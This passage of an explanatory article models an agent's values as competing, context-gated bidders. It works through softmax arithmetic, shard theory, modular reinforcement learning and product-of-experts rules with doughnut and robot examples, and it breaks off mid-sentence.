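# Modeling an agent's values as competing, context-gated bidders for action

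## What does it mean to say that an agent's values bid for actions?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a trained computer program. Some models give an agent several values, where a value is a part of the agent that consistently favours some actions or outcomes over others. They do so because the behaviour of people and animals often looks messier than the pursuit of one goal, which is how the simplest theories of choice explain it. Each value bids by supporting or opposing each available action, the situation affects how much each bid counts, and a rule uses the bids to select one action. Ethologists, roboticists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all proposed such rules, and the rules make different predictions about what an agent with mixed motives will do.

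The usual metaphor is an auction. A bid is a number representing how strongly a value supports or opposes a given action in a given situation. Unlike bidders in a real auction, values don't pay anything, and a value need not contain any information about the other values. For example, when a thirsty deer reaches a waterhole that smells faintly of wolf, its thirst might bid 4 for drinking and 0 for bolting, and its fear might bid the reverse.

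The smell affects the deer's behaviour through a second number, the context gate, which depends on the situation and scales all of one value's bids together. With no wolf about, the gate on fear might be 0.1, so that its bid of 4 counts as 0.4. A fresh scent might raise the gate to 2, and the same bid then counts as 8. Fear favours bolting over drinking in both cases, and the gate changes only how much its bids count. Keeping the two numbers separate allows a modeller to hold an animal's values fixed while its behaviour changes from hour to hour. However, a bid of 4 with a gate of 0.5 has the same effect as a bid of 2 with a gate of 1, so watching the deer in a single situation cannot distinguish them.

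### From scores to probabilities

Agents rarely do the same thing every time, so many of these models describe behaviour by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Getting from bids to a policy usually takes two steps. First every action receives a single score, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Then a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials:

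P(action) = exp(logit of that action) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all actions

Three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only the differences between logits matter, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. An action whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and no action with a finite logit has a probability of exactly zero.

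Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. That version also multiplies every score by a number, β, before taking the exponential. With the scores above, a β of 3 gives probabilities of roughly 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent, while a β of zero makes all three actions equally likely. Pitis looked for axioms behind the formula because earlier justifications, from robustness, exploration and optimisation, had not singled it out. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that modern neural networks use the same formula at their output layer. A language model computes a logit for every item in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts those logits into the probability of each possible next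 item.

This arithmetic assumes that a bid of 4 from thirst equals a bid of 4 from fear. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, traces that assumption through several sciences and finds that researchers differ widely on what the currency measures. Their candidates include pleasure, pain and biological fitness. A modeller can avoid the question by choosing whatever bids reproduce the behaviour, which is reasonable as long as those bids also predict something new.

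### Dominance, conflict and drift

A model of values as bidders should first predict dominance. A value dominates when it determines the action even though other values favour something else, as when a frightened deer runs despite being parched. A deer that drinks when nothing frightens it doesn't show dominance, because no other value favours a different action. A good model identifies the situations in which each value dominates and how abruptly control passes from one value to another as a gate rises.

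Values conflict when two or more of them are active and favour incompatible actions. A value is active when its gate is open wide enough to affect what the agent does. In a conflict, the strongest value may determine the action entirely, or the agent may compromise or dither. The agent may even do something that none of the active values favours, as when birds caught between attacking and fleeing sometimes peck at the grass.

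Drift is a lasting change in the gates or bids, caused by learning or reflection. The wolf's scent opens the gate on the deer's fear, but this alone is not drift, because the gate closes again when the scent fades. If the deer survives an ambush and every snapped twig opens that gate for the rest of its life, its values have drifted.

### Drives and subagents

Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz, two founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, each had a version of this idea before it was described in terms of bidding, as *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* recounts. Tinbergen proposed a hierarchy of "centres". Centres at the same level compete, as bidders do, by inhibiting one another, and higher centres regulate lower ones, so behaviour emerges from a kind of decision tree. External stimuli and internal states both feed into the centres, but Tinbergen did not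 work out how the intensity of an internal state would affect them. Lorenz's "hydraulic" model included intensity: a drive builds up like water in a tank, and the accumulated pressure together with an outside stimulus releases the behaviour. This release mechanism resembles the gate in the bidding model.

Kaj Sotala brought bidding into the discussion of human motives. Sotala (2019) argued in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* that treating a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is a useful simplification that sometimes fails. The alternative is to model the mind as a group of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals. In one essay of the series, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, these subagents send bids for and against actions to a selection mechanism, which some neuroscientists locate in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

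The essay's example is a diner in Jurassic Park. Hunger has been winning with its bid to keep eating, and its success holds the threat system down. Two velociraptors crash through the window. The threat system's bid to run shoots up, the selection mechanism responds by inhibiting hunger, and this widens the threat system's lead still further, until the diner leaps from the chair. (The velociraptor, whose own hunger has also won the bidding, is faster.)

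In Sotala's account, a bid's influence depends on how likely the subagent thinks it is that an action is best, and on a weight that reflects how important the subagent's concern is in the present situation. This weight is the context gate. These weights can also drift, as when a person wants to stop reaching for the phone whenever they are bored. At first, the new habit of letting the mind wander wins only when a deliberate, goal-directed subagent supports it. With repetition, reinforcement gives the new habit's bids more weight, and eventually it wins without that support.

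The essay is less consistent about the rule itself. Some of its subagents are "protectors", which formed to keep the person out of situations that once proved catastrophic. Early in the essay, a protector can override the part of the mind that plans. Later, protectors are subagents whose bids carry especially heavy weight. Enough other subagents bidding together can beat a heavily weighted protector, but not one with a veto. The difference is hard to notice in ordinary conversation, but anyone building a formal model has to choose between the two mechanisms.

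### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where the bidders come from. The theory covers agents that learn by reinforcement, where a signal, such as sugar on the tongue or a reward from a programmer, strengthens the computations that led to it. Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes their definition of a shard as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In other words, past rewards leave influences on the agent's decisions, and each influence becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it.

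*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby whose early movements are close to random. One movement happens to put a lollipop on its tongue, and hardwired circuits respond to the sugar by strengthening whatever the brain had just started doing differently. The next time the baby sees a bright red disk, it is more likely to make the same reaching movement. If crying then happens to bring the disk within reach, the circuits strengthen crying too, and the computations for crying and reaching chain together. After many such episodes, the child has a lollipop shard, which responds to many different cues with many different behaviours.

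On this account, reward shapes the agent during training, but the trained agent need not care about reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives the example of replacing the reward function with one that never rewards anything. Under some learning algorithms, the agent would behave as before, because nothing would alter the computations it has already learned. According to the list of theses that opens the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), shards generally concern things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, more than raw sensations; they bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped; and the more agentic shards eventually seize power.

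A shard is less agentic than a subagent in the strong sense. A subagent that wants sweets works out where they are and plans a route to the shop. A simple sweets shard does nothing until sweets come into view, and then it triggers a reaching movement. Udell says an intelligent planner is a poor model of such a circuit. But large shards, built from many small ones, can become intelligent. Udell's example is a student who turns down the top law school on the list for fear of becoming an egotist there. In Udell's account, the student's other shards foresee that law school would keep reinforcing the egotistical shard, so they use their influence against going while they still outweigh that shard.

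The distinction between reflexes and planners is also blurred in Sotala's account, which counts an old habit that merely reacts to boredom as a subagent. The distinction hardly matters for calculating a single decision, since both can supply a numerical bid. But it matters a lot for value drift, because only a value that can foresee its own decline can act to prevent it.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) interprets shards as loosely connected circuits in a neural network. Each circuit activates more strongly the more the current situation resembles ones that led to reward in the past, and the circuits then compete through something like a softmax. The essay also describes two alternatives. The network might first classify its situation and then produce the one fitting action, so that no bids for rival actions ever form. Or it might be "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly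 adjusts everything and there are no separate bidders. Researchers have since looked for shards, notably in a network that learned to find cheese in a maze.

One contributor to the 2026 discussion thinks the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well but calls it "dangerously incomplete", because an agent's many values could merge into a single goal as it becomes more intelligent and reflects more.

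### The missing numbers

An early and more basic complaint came from Baker, who saw promise in shard theory but wrote in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* that it had a "dreadful problem": nobody could attach numbers to its concepts, so it was hard to prove any explanation in its terms wrong. If every action happened "because a shard bid for it", the bid explains nothing. A critic quoted in the comments on *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. The lack of a combining rule is the worst of these gaps, because without one even a complete list of shards and weights would not be enough to predict behaviour.

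Baker tried to supply some numbers. The imagined agent moves between rooms and has two shards, one that likes doughnuts and one that likes being thin. Each has a bidding power that varies with the context:

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

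Baker left open whether to add or multiply the table's entries when two contexts hold at once. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, adding gives the doughnut shard 15 against 2 for its rival, or 88 per cent of the total, while multiplying gives 50 against 1, or 98 per cent. The choice affects even entries of 1, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, while adding 1 would give a shard extra power for every irrelevant feature of the room. Baker also suspected that a second doughnut should count for less than the first, but didn't know how much less and hoped experiments would settle it.

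The choice concerns how several features of a situation combine into one shard's gate. Baker proposed no rule for how the bids of several shards then combine into an action. The more durable contribution may be a standard for when a shard explanation fails. Suppose a modeller explains a maze-running program with one shard for cheese and another for the top right corner. The explanation fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the program's moves. It also fails if the only function that works is a list of every possible situation with the right move beside each, because such a list compresses nothing.

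Drori later tried to reduce this vagueness by defining a shard precisely enough to code. Drori proposes recording the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters, then training a second, simpler network to rebuild each change from a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern would count as a shard. Drori describes the definitions as somewhat arbitrary and expects memory problems, since each recorded change can be as large as the network itself. Even if the method worked, it would only identify the shards, and how their bids combine would remain an open question.

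### A doughnut, three options and four rules

A smaller version of Baker's problem makes that last question easy to work by hand. An agent has a doughnut in front of it and can eat it, eat half of it or leave it. Two values bid:

| Action | Appetite's bid | Health's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the doughnut | 3 | 0 |
| Eat half | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it | 0 | 3 |

A context gate multiplies each value's bids, so a gate of 1 leaves them unchanged. Skipping lunch might raise the gate on appetite to 2, turning its bids into 6, 4 and 0, and a morning at the doctor's could do the same for health. When both gates are high, the two values conflict, because appetite favours eating the doughnut and health favours leaving it. Eating half is second best for both, one point behind the favourite at a gate of 1. Whether the agent ever eats half depends on the rule that combines the bids.

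The additive-logit model adds up the gated bids for each action and feeds the totals to a softmax. A product of experts turns each value's bids into a separate probability distribution, multiplies the distributions action by action, and rescales the result to sum to one. Subsumption, a design from robotics, stacks the values in layers and lets a higher layer replace or block the output of a lower one. In models of the basal ganglia, each candidate action has a salience, which is its urgency on a shared scale, and the circuit releases the most salient action and holds back the rest.

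## What happens if the values' bids are added together?

Adding is the simplest of the four rules. The additive-logit model gives each action this logit:

logit(a, c) = Σᵢ gᵢ(c) × bᵢ(a, c)

Here a is the action, c is the context, bᵢ(a, c) is the bid of value i, and gᵢ(c) is the gate on that value.

With both gates at 1, the bids on the doughnut add up to 3 for eating it, 4 for eating half and 3 for leaving it. The softmax turns these totals into probabilities of about 21, 58 and 21 per cent, so the most likely action is one that neither value bids highest on. If a very long morning without food raises appetite's gate to 3, the totals become 9, 8 and 3. The agent then eats the whole doughnut about 73 per cent of the time, eats half about 27 per cent of the time, and leaves it alone roughly once in 550 tries.

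### A matter of scale

The softmax divides every action's exponential by the same sum, so that sum cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives the log-odds between actions a and a′:

log(P(a) ÷ P(a′)) = Σᵢ gᵢ(c) × (bᵢ(a, c) − bᵢ(a′, c))

The log-odds between two actions are linear in the gates. Raising a value's gate by one point shifts them by the difference between that value's bids for the two actions, regardless of the other gates. Between eating the whole doughnut and eating half, appetite's difference is +1 and health's is −2, so the log-odds are appetite's gate minus twice health's gate. If health's gate stays at 1, leaving the doughnut is most likely when appetite's gate is below 0.5, eating half is most likely between 0.5 and 2, and eating the whole doughnut is most likely above 2. Control therefore passes from health to appetite through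 a compromise. The shift is smooth because each extra point on appetite's gate multiplies the odds of eating the whole doughnut rather than half by about 2.7.

Only differences between bids appear in the formula, so a value that bids 50 for every action has no influence. A value dominates when its bids differ widely between actions, even if it is wrong or concerns something unimportant. For example, if an agent's interest in survival favors one option by one point and its taste for sugar favors the other by five, the agent will usually choose the sugar.

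The number of values on each side also matters. Five values that each favour leaving the doughnut by one point outweigh a single value that favours eating it by four. No value has a veto, because other values can always outbid a finite bid. The additive model therefore captures one of the two kinds of protector in Sotala's account, the kind with a heavy weight, but not the kind that can override everything else.

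The additive model is informative only if something constrains the bids. If they can take any value in any context, a single value can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance, by bidding the logarithm of each action's probability. Fixing the bids and letting only the gates vary makes the model much easier to refute. With the doughnut bids above, eating half can never be less likely than both alternatives unless gates can be negative. Eating the whole doughnut is more likely than eating half only if appetite's gate is more than twice health's, and leaving it is more likely than eating half only if health's gate is more than twice appetite's. Suppose an agent ate the doughnut 45 per cent of the time, left it 45 per cent of the time and ate half 10 per cent of the time. Fitting that behaviour would take a gate of −1.5 on both values, which would mean that appetite favoured going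 without and health favoured eating doughnuts. Observing this pattern would therefore mean giving up either these bids or the additive rule.

### Conflict that looks like indifference

If the agent can't choose to eat half, appetite bids 3 for eating and health bids 3 for leaving, so the totals are equal and the agent does each equally often. It would do the same if both bids were 300, or if it had no appetite and no interest in health and both totals were 0. Strong opposed bids can therefore cancel completely, and the agent's choices in that one context then don't reveal them.

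A modeller can reveal the conflict by changing a gate. Suppose each value bids 30 for its favourite action, and the smell of baking raises appetite's gate from 1 to 1.1. The totals become 33 and 30, and the probability of eating rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If each value bids only 3, the same smell raises the probability to 57 per cent, and if neither value bids, the smell has no effect. The model predicts that a deeply conflicted agent will look indifferent, but that a small change in context will greatly shift its choice.

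Adding bids can also select an action that no module scores highest. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. It can turn left, go straight or turn right. One module scores these actions 0, 0.6 and 1, and another scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. Going straight has the highest total, 1.1, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest total drives into the wall, although either module alone would have made it turn.

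But the scores are partly at fault. The collision-avoidance module gives going straight 0.6, even though that means driving into a wall. If it gave 0, as one would hope, going straight would total 0.5 and lose to either turn. Adding bids can avoid a bad compromise as long as the values give it low bids, so their bids have to reflect what each action leads to.

### Long-run values as bids

In reinforcement learning, Q-values are a natural candidate for such bids. A Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. If an agent's reward is the sum of several rewards, such as one for food and one for safety, each has its own Q-value. These add up exactly to the Q-value of the total reward as long as they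 are all calculated for the same future policy.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents this way. Each subagent has its own reward function and sends its Q-values for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. This amounts to a softmax with a very large β. They argue that this design has advantages over one in which subagents only recommend actions. The doughnut example shows one advantage. If the subagents could only recommend actions, appetite would recommend eating the doughnut and health would recommend leaving it, and neither would recommend eating half, though both rate it highly.

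The same year, Sprague and Ballard (2003) presented GM-Sarsa(0), where GM stands for "greatest mass", in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) treats the two methods as equivalent and illustrates their appeal with a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner must distinguish 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf, while separate modules for food and for the wolf need to distinguish only 625 each.

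Sarsa is a learning algorithm that updates a module's Q-values after each step, using the next action that the agent takes. Q-learning instead uses the next action that would be best for the module. Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa subagents lead to the best policy for the agent as a whole and that Q-learning subagents do not.

### Modules that plan as if alone

Q-learning fails here because each module computes its bids as though it will control every later action. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to taking the maximum before adding. The agent should add up the modules' Q-values for each possible next action and then take the highest total. Instead, each module takes the Q-value of its own best next action, and the agent adds up these values. The result is never too low, and it is too high whenever the modules disagree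 about the best next action, because the agent can't take several different actions at once.

In their simplest example, the agent can take goal 1, take goal 2 or wait, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The bids for taking either goal add up to 1. Each module computes 0.9 for waiting, as if the agent would take that module's goal on the next turn. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, and the agent waits forever.

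This resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between food and water because it has no reason to prefer either. Tossing a coin would save the donkey, but it wouldn't help this agent, because waiting scores higher than every other action. A softmax over the same totals would eventually free the agent, but at each step there would still be about a 53 per cent chance of waiting.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. With two equal goals, one appears whenever γ is above 0.5, so only patient agents get stuck. Attractors don't occur in some tasks, such as scheduling jobs where no action is worse for any module than losing a turn. They can occur in a maze, where a step towards one fruit is often a step away from others.

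One test used Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions, each with its own module, and two ghosts that move at random. When γ was 0.9 and each module planned as if it alone controlled Pac-Boy, he went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 gave near-optimal play, but it also gave distant fruit so little weight that slight noise in the rewards could obscure it. Modules that instead predicted the whole agent's next action also played near-optimally with γ at 0.9, and they handled noise far better. This method is guaranteed to find the best policy only if every module can see the full state, which removes much of the efficiency gained by using modules.

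*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, describes a stranger failure caused by the same error. An agent directly below a treasure kept walking into the wall beside it until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The gold module's Q-values were calculated as if the agent could still collect gold elsewhere after hitting the wall, and the treasure module's as if it could still collect the treasure. The researchers' solution was to find the action with the highest total Q-value and update every module as though the agent will take that action. They proved that, when the Q-values are stored in a table, this method converges to the best policy and to the correct Q-values for each module.

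These results limit how independent the bidders can be. A value can bid without information about the other values' goals, but if its bids are long-run forecasts, they are accurate only when they account for what the whole agent will do. A lasting change in one value's gate can therefore make every other value's bids out of date.

### Measuring a value's influence

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applies the additive approach to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. Its algorithm, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network chooses actions, others estimate Q-values, and the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. SAC-D estimates a separate Q-value for each component of the reward and adds them using fixed weights. The ideal policy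 under SAC's objective gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its total Q-value divided by the weight on the bonus. SAC-D is therefore close to an additive-logit model, although its policy network only approximates that ideal and its weights don't vary with context.

Learning many Q-values is harder than learning one, and a naive version of SAC-D did clearly worse than SAC across eight simulated tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues found two causes. SAC keeps two estimates of each Q-value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for every component made the total too low, so SAC-D uses all the estimates from whichever network has the lower total. The components' training updates to the shared network also conflicted, and a method for reconciling them helped. With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though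 its scores varied more, so keeping the values separate need not make an agent less competent.

MacGlashan and colleagues also used the separate Q-values to measure dominance. They compare the small adjustment to an action that would most improve the total Q-value with the one that would most improve the total without a given component. The distance between the two adjustments is that component's influence. Since the total is a sum, this distance is the component's weight times how steeply its own Q-value changes with the action. In one of their illustrations, a component contributes a large amount to the total but has little influence, because it contributes nearly the same amount whatever the agent does.

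Influence can also reveal the hidden conflicts described above. If two components pull equally hard in opposite directions, the total pull is zero, but each component has high influence. In an indifferent agent, all the influences are close to zero.

One of the simulated robots is a two-legged walker on an obstacle course. Its reward includes one component for moving forward and another that penalizes falling. In one run by a trained walker, the forward component dominated except at two points. At the edge of a pit, the falling component dominated until the walker had steadied itself. It dominated again later, when the walker reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, so the walker stood still rather than topple over.

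Early in training, the falling component dominated almost everywhere. An untrained walker falls often and rarely makes progress, so it learns about falling first, and many walkers stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues lowered the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. The walkers then made more progress early on and learned faster. This is good evidence that the falling component had been holding them back, because reducing its weight changed what they did.

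The method works only if someone has already divided the reward into labelled parts. The same total can be divided in many other ways, which is a serious problem when nobody supplied the labels. The Q-values also describe only the policy that the agent has learned under its current weights, so we cannot use them to predict how it would behave if it retrained under different weights.

### One scale for every value

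Multiplying all the values' bids by the same number only makes the agent more or less predictable, as changing β does. But multiplying just one value's bids by 10 makes that value count ten times as much in the sum, even though its own ranking of the actions stays the same. The additive model therefore needs an exchange rate between values, which can't be derived from any single value on its own.

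Simpkins and Isbell showed the effect with the rabbit. Meeting the wolf lost the rabbit 1 point in one module, and finding food earned it 1 point in the other. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the agent that added the bids settled at a clearly lower score.

They also report an impossibility result, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions, no rule for combining modules can satisfy five conditions:

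- It works for any set of modules.
- It follows the modules when they all agree.
- Whether a third action is available doesn't affect a module's preference between two others.
- Rescaling one module doesn't change the choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

Addition gives up the fourth condition. Simpkins and Isbell kept it by adding an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each situation. Their rabbit scored about as well as the summed one did with matching reward scales, and multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 didn't hurt its performance. But the arbitrator needs its own reward, which they set at 0 for meeting the wolf, 1 for finding food and 0.5 for an uneventful step, so they still had to choose an exchange rate between food and safety. Because the arbitrator follows one module at a time, it also can't pick an action that is second best for both.

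Tajmajer kept the sum but rescaled the bids so that, in every situation, each module's lowest Q-value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This puts all the modules in the same units, but it also makes a trivial preference look as large as a vital one. Tajmajer restored the difference by multiplying each module's rescaled bids by a decision value, a learned estimate of how much reward or punishment is near, which acts as a context gate. If the vacuum cleaner's collision module has a decision value of 1 near the wall and its cleaning module has 0.2, the totals for left, straight and right become 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and the robot turns right.

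The results were mixed. Tajmajer trained simulated cleaners with and without decision values, then changed the priorities of their three objectives: avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging. Relative to their own starting scores, the cleaners with decision values did better in seven of nine cases. But they started from a worse score, −75.9 against −38.5, and their total reward was higher in only four of the ten settings. Three of those four were the settings that gave cleaning top priority. In those three, the gates worked as intended, and cleaners without them crashed far more often.

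### Odds that ignore the menu

A further weakness comes from the softmax. The log-odds between two actions depend only on the bids for those two actions, so adding a third option lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. Without the half portion, eating the doughnut and leaving it each have a probability of 50 per cent. Adding the half portion lowers both to about 21 per cent.

If a second, identical doughnut replaces the half, and the agent can eat only one, all three options have a total of 3, so the probability of eating a doughnut rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With ten identical doughnuts, it is 91 per cent. The agent's hunger and concern for health haven't changed. The probability rises because the model counts each identical doughnut as a separate option.

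The obvious repair is to count identical doughnuts as one action. That works here, but a modeller then needs a rule for when two actions are the same, and even a glazed doughnut and a jam doughnut are hard to classify. Another repair is to treat the menu as part of the context, so that gates and bids can change when a new option appears. This can fit any pattern of choices, but unless some simple rule links the menu to the bids, it compresses nothing and so fails the test proposed in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*.

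## Is multiplying the values' probabilities any different from adding their bids?

For a single decision it makes no difference, as long as each value's probabilities come from a softmax of its bids. Let b₁ and b₂ be the gated bids of two values, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the sums by which the softmax divides. Then:

P₁(a) × P₂(a) = (exp(b₁(a)) ÷ Z₁) × (exp(b₂(a)) ÷ Z₂) = exp(b₁(a) + b₂(a)) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂)

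P(a) = exp(b₁(a) + b₂(a)) ÷ sum of exp(b₁ + b₂) over all actions

The second line follows because Z₁ × Z₂ is the same for every action, so it cancels when the products are rescaled to sum to one. A product of softmax policies is therefore a softmax of summed bids, which is the additive-logit model. With appetite alone, the agent would eat the doughnut, eat half or leave it with probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. With health alone, the same probabilities apply in reverse order. Multiplying the two policies and rescaling gives 21, 58 and 21 per cent, the same result as adding the bids. A context gate g becomes an exponent on that value's policy, because exp(b) to the power g is exp(g × b).

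The product therefore makes the same predictions as the additive model, including that conflict between values can look like indifference and that the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. But thinking in probabilities raises questions that are easy to miss when adding bids: how much the weights should total, whether one value can forbid an action, and whether to combine probabilities for single steps or whole plans.

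### Agreement or dictatorship

In *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) proposed modelling complicated data by multiplying the probabilities from many simple models, called experts. For sentences, one expert might favour strings whose tenses agree, and another might favour strings whose adjectives are in the right order. Neither is enough to generate a sentence alone, but their product favours strings that satisfy both constraints. A product can be much more sharply focused than any of its experts, while a mixture, which averages the probabilities, can't be sharper than its members.

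Hinton acknowledged that averaging experts' log-probabilities was an old idea. Earlier research had mostly looked for the best weights for combining experts that had already been built, whereas Hinton trained the experts together. In simulations, experts that first specialised separately were far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

Hinton also describes a simple but slow way to sample from a product. It draws an outcome from each expert independently, and redraws them all until they match. The draws from appetite and health would match in about 12 per cent of rounds, and 58 per cent of those matches would be on eating half. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with sampling from a mixture, which means choosing one expert at random and drawing from that expert alone.

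A third rule, the logarithmic pool, raises each distribution to a weight before multiplying, and the weights sum to one. With equal weights, the three rules give:

| Rule | Eat the doughnut | Eat half | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Logarithmic pool | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Mixture | 37% | 26% | 37% |

The mixture is a random dictatorship, in which the agent tosses a coin and acts on appetite if it lands heads and on health if it lands tails. Under either value alone, the agent would have a 26 per cent chance of eating half, so it has the same chance under the mixture, even if the coin is biased. The product and the logarithmic pool make eating half more likely because neither value gives it a low probability.

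This difference is visible in behaviour. Adding the doughnut bids can produce probabilities of 45, 10 and 45 per cent only if the gates are negative. A mixture produces them if both gates are set to 2.2, which makes each value more decisive, and a fair coin toss then selects which value to follow.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo derive both pools from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is large when the first often produces something that is nearly impossible under the second. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average divergence from the pool to its members, so it gives little probability to anything that is nearly impossible under any member. The mixture minimises the weighted average divergence from the members to the pool, so it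 gives some probability to whatever any member often produces.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The plain product gives both values an exponent of 1, while the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives each an exponent of 1/2. Halving the exponents halves every total logit, so the pool is the same policy as the product with half the β. Both rules therefore rank the actions identically, but the product concentrates more probability on the highest-ranked ones.

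Whether that extra decisiveness is justified depends on where the probabilities come from. Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of rain at 70 per cent. Multiplying their forecasts and rescaling gives 84 per cent, which is correct if the chance was 50 per cent before they saw any evidence and each has independent evidence. If both looked at the same satellite picture, the chance is still 70 per cent, which is what the logarithmic pool gives.

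Values can share evidence too. If the same lollipops formed both a craving for sugar and a craving for sweets, multiplying the two policies counts those lollipops twice. With two exact copies of appetite, the agent would eat the whole doughnut 88 per cent of the time, up from 70.5 per cent with one. Hinton similarly notes that giving an expert a weight of 100 is like having 100 copies of it. He also recommends raising separately trained experts to fractional powers before multiplying them.

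Hinton cites a result that, if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the pool's error, measured as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the pool, is at most the weighted average of the experts' errors. The improvement over that average is greatest when the experts are very different. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) proves that the best such pool predicts at least as well as the best single expert. The plain product has no such guarantee. For example, if the true chance of rain is 70 per cent, the product of the two forecasts is worse than either forecast.

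### Who has a veto?

Any expert in a product can rule out an action by giving it zero probability. Hinton (2000), an earlier version of the same work, relies on a milder form of this, in which an outcome gets a low probability if it satisfies one expert's constraint but violates another's.

Suppose the doughnut contains peanuts, and a third value, fear of an allergic reaction, assigns a probability of 0.1 per cent to eating all of it and the same to eating half. The product of the three policies leaves the doughnut 99.6 per cent of the time. An equal mixture still eats some of it 42 per cent of the time, because two times out of three it follows the policy of appetite or health alone.

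A near-zero probability doesn't strictly veto an action, though. If hunger raises the gate on appetite to 4, an agent that multiplies the values' probabilities eats the whole peanut doughnut 79 per cent of the time.

A true veto needs a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. Allowing zeros therefore takes the product beyond the additive model and captures, though rather crudely, the protectors in Sotala's account that no coalition can outvote. Zero to any positive power is zero, so turning down a value's gate weakens its ordinary preferences but leaves its veto intact until the gate reaches exactly zero. Every value can have a veto, including foolish ones. If appetite gives zero to leaving the doughnut, health gives zero to eating all of it, and a dislike of waste gives zero to eating half, every product is zero and the rule gives no policy.

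### Plans with more than one step

The two lines of algebra apply to a single choice. In a sequence of choices, multiplying the values' probabilities at each step can give a different policy from multiplying their probabilities for whole plans.

Suppose an agent chooses between two cafés, and appetite and health each give both cafés a probability of 50 per cent. The first café serves only soup. At the second, appetite gives the doughnut 90 per cent and the salad 10 per cent, and health gives the reverse. Multiplying the probabilities at each step leaves the choice of café at 50–50. Multiplying the probabilities of whole plans makes the first café 85 per cent likely, because the values' plans match more often there. The normalising sums, which cancelled within a single choice, now differ between the cafés. Unlike a step-by-step product, a product over whole plans therefore steers the agent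 away from situations in which its values will conflict.

Good plans also depend on what the agent will do later. As described earlier, adding long-run bids fails when each module plans as if it will control every later action. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) works out how much worse this mistake can make the combined policy when policies are softmax. Its method, soft Q-learning, includes a bonus for unpredictability, as SAC does. When that bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy is a softmax of the Q-values, so averaging the Q-values from two tasks gives the logarithmic pool of the two policies, with a weight of a half on each.

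The average is never lower than the true Q-value for the combined task, in which the reward is the average of the two rewards. It can be too high, for the same reason as with those modules. Haarnoja and colleagues proved a limit on the error. At each future state, they measure how far apart the two policies are by

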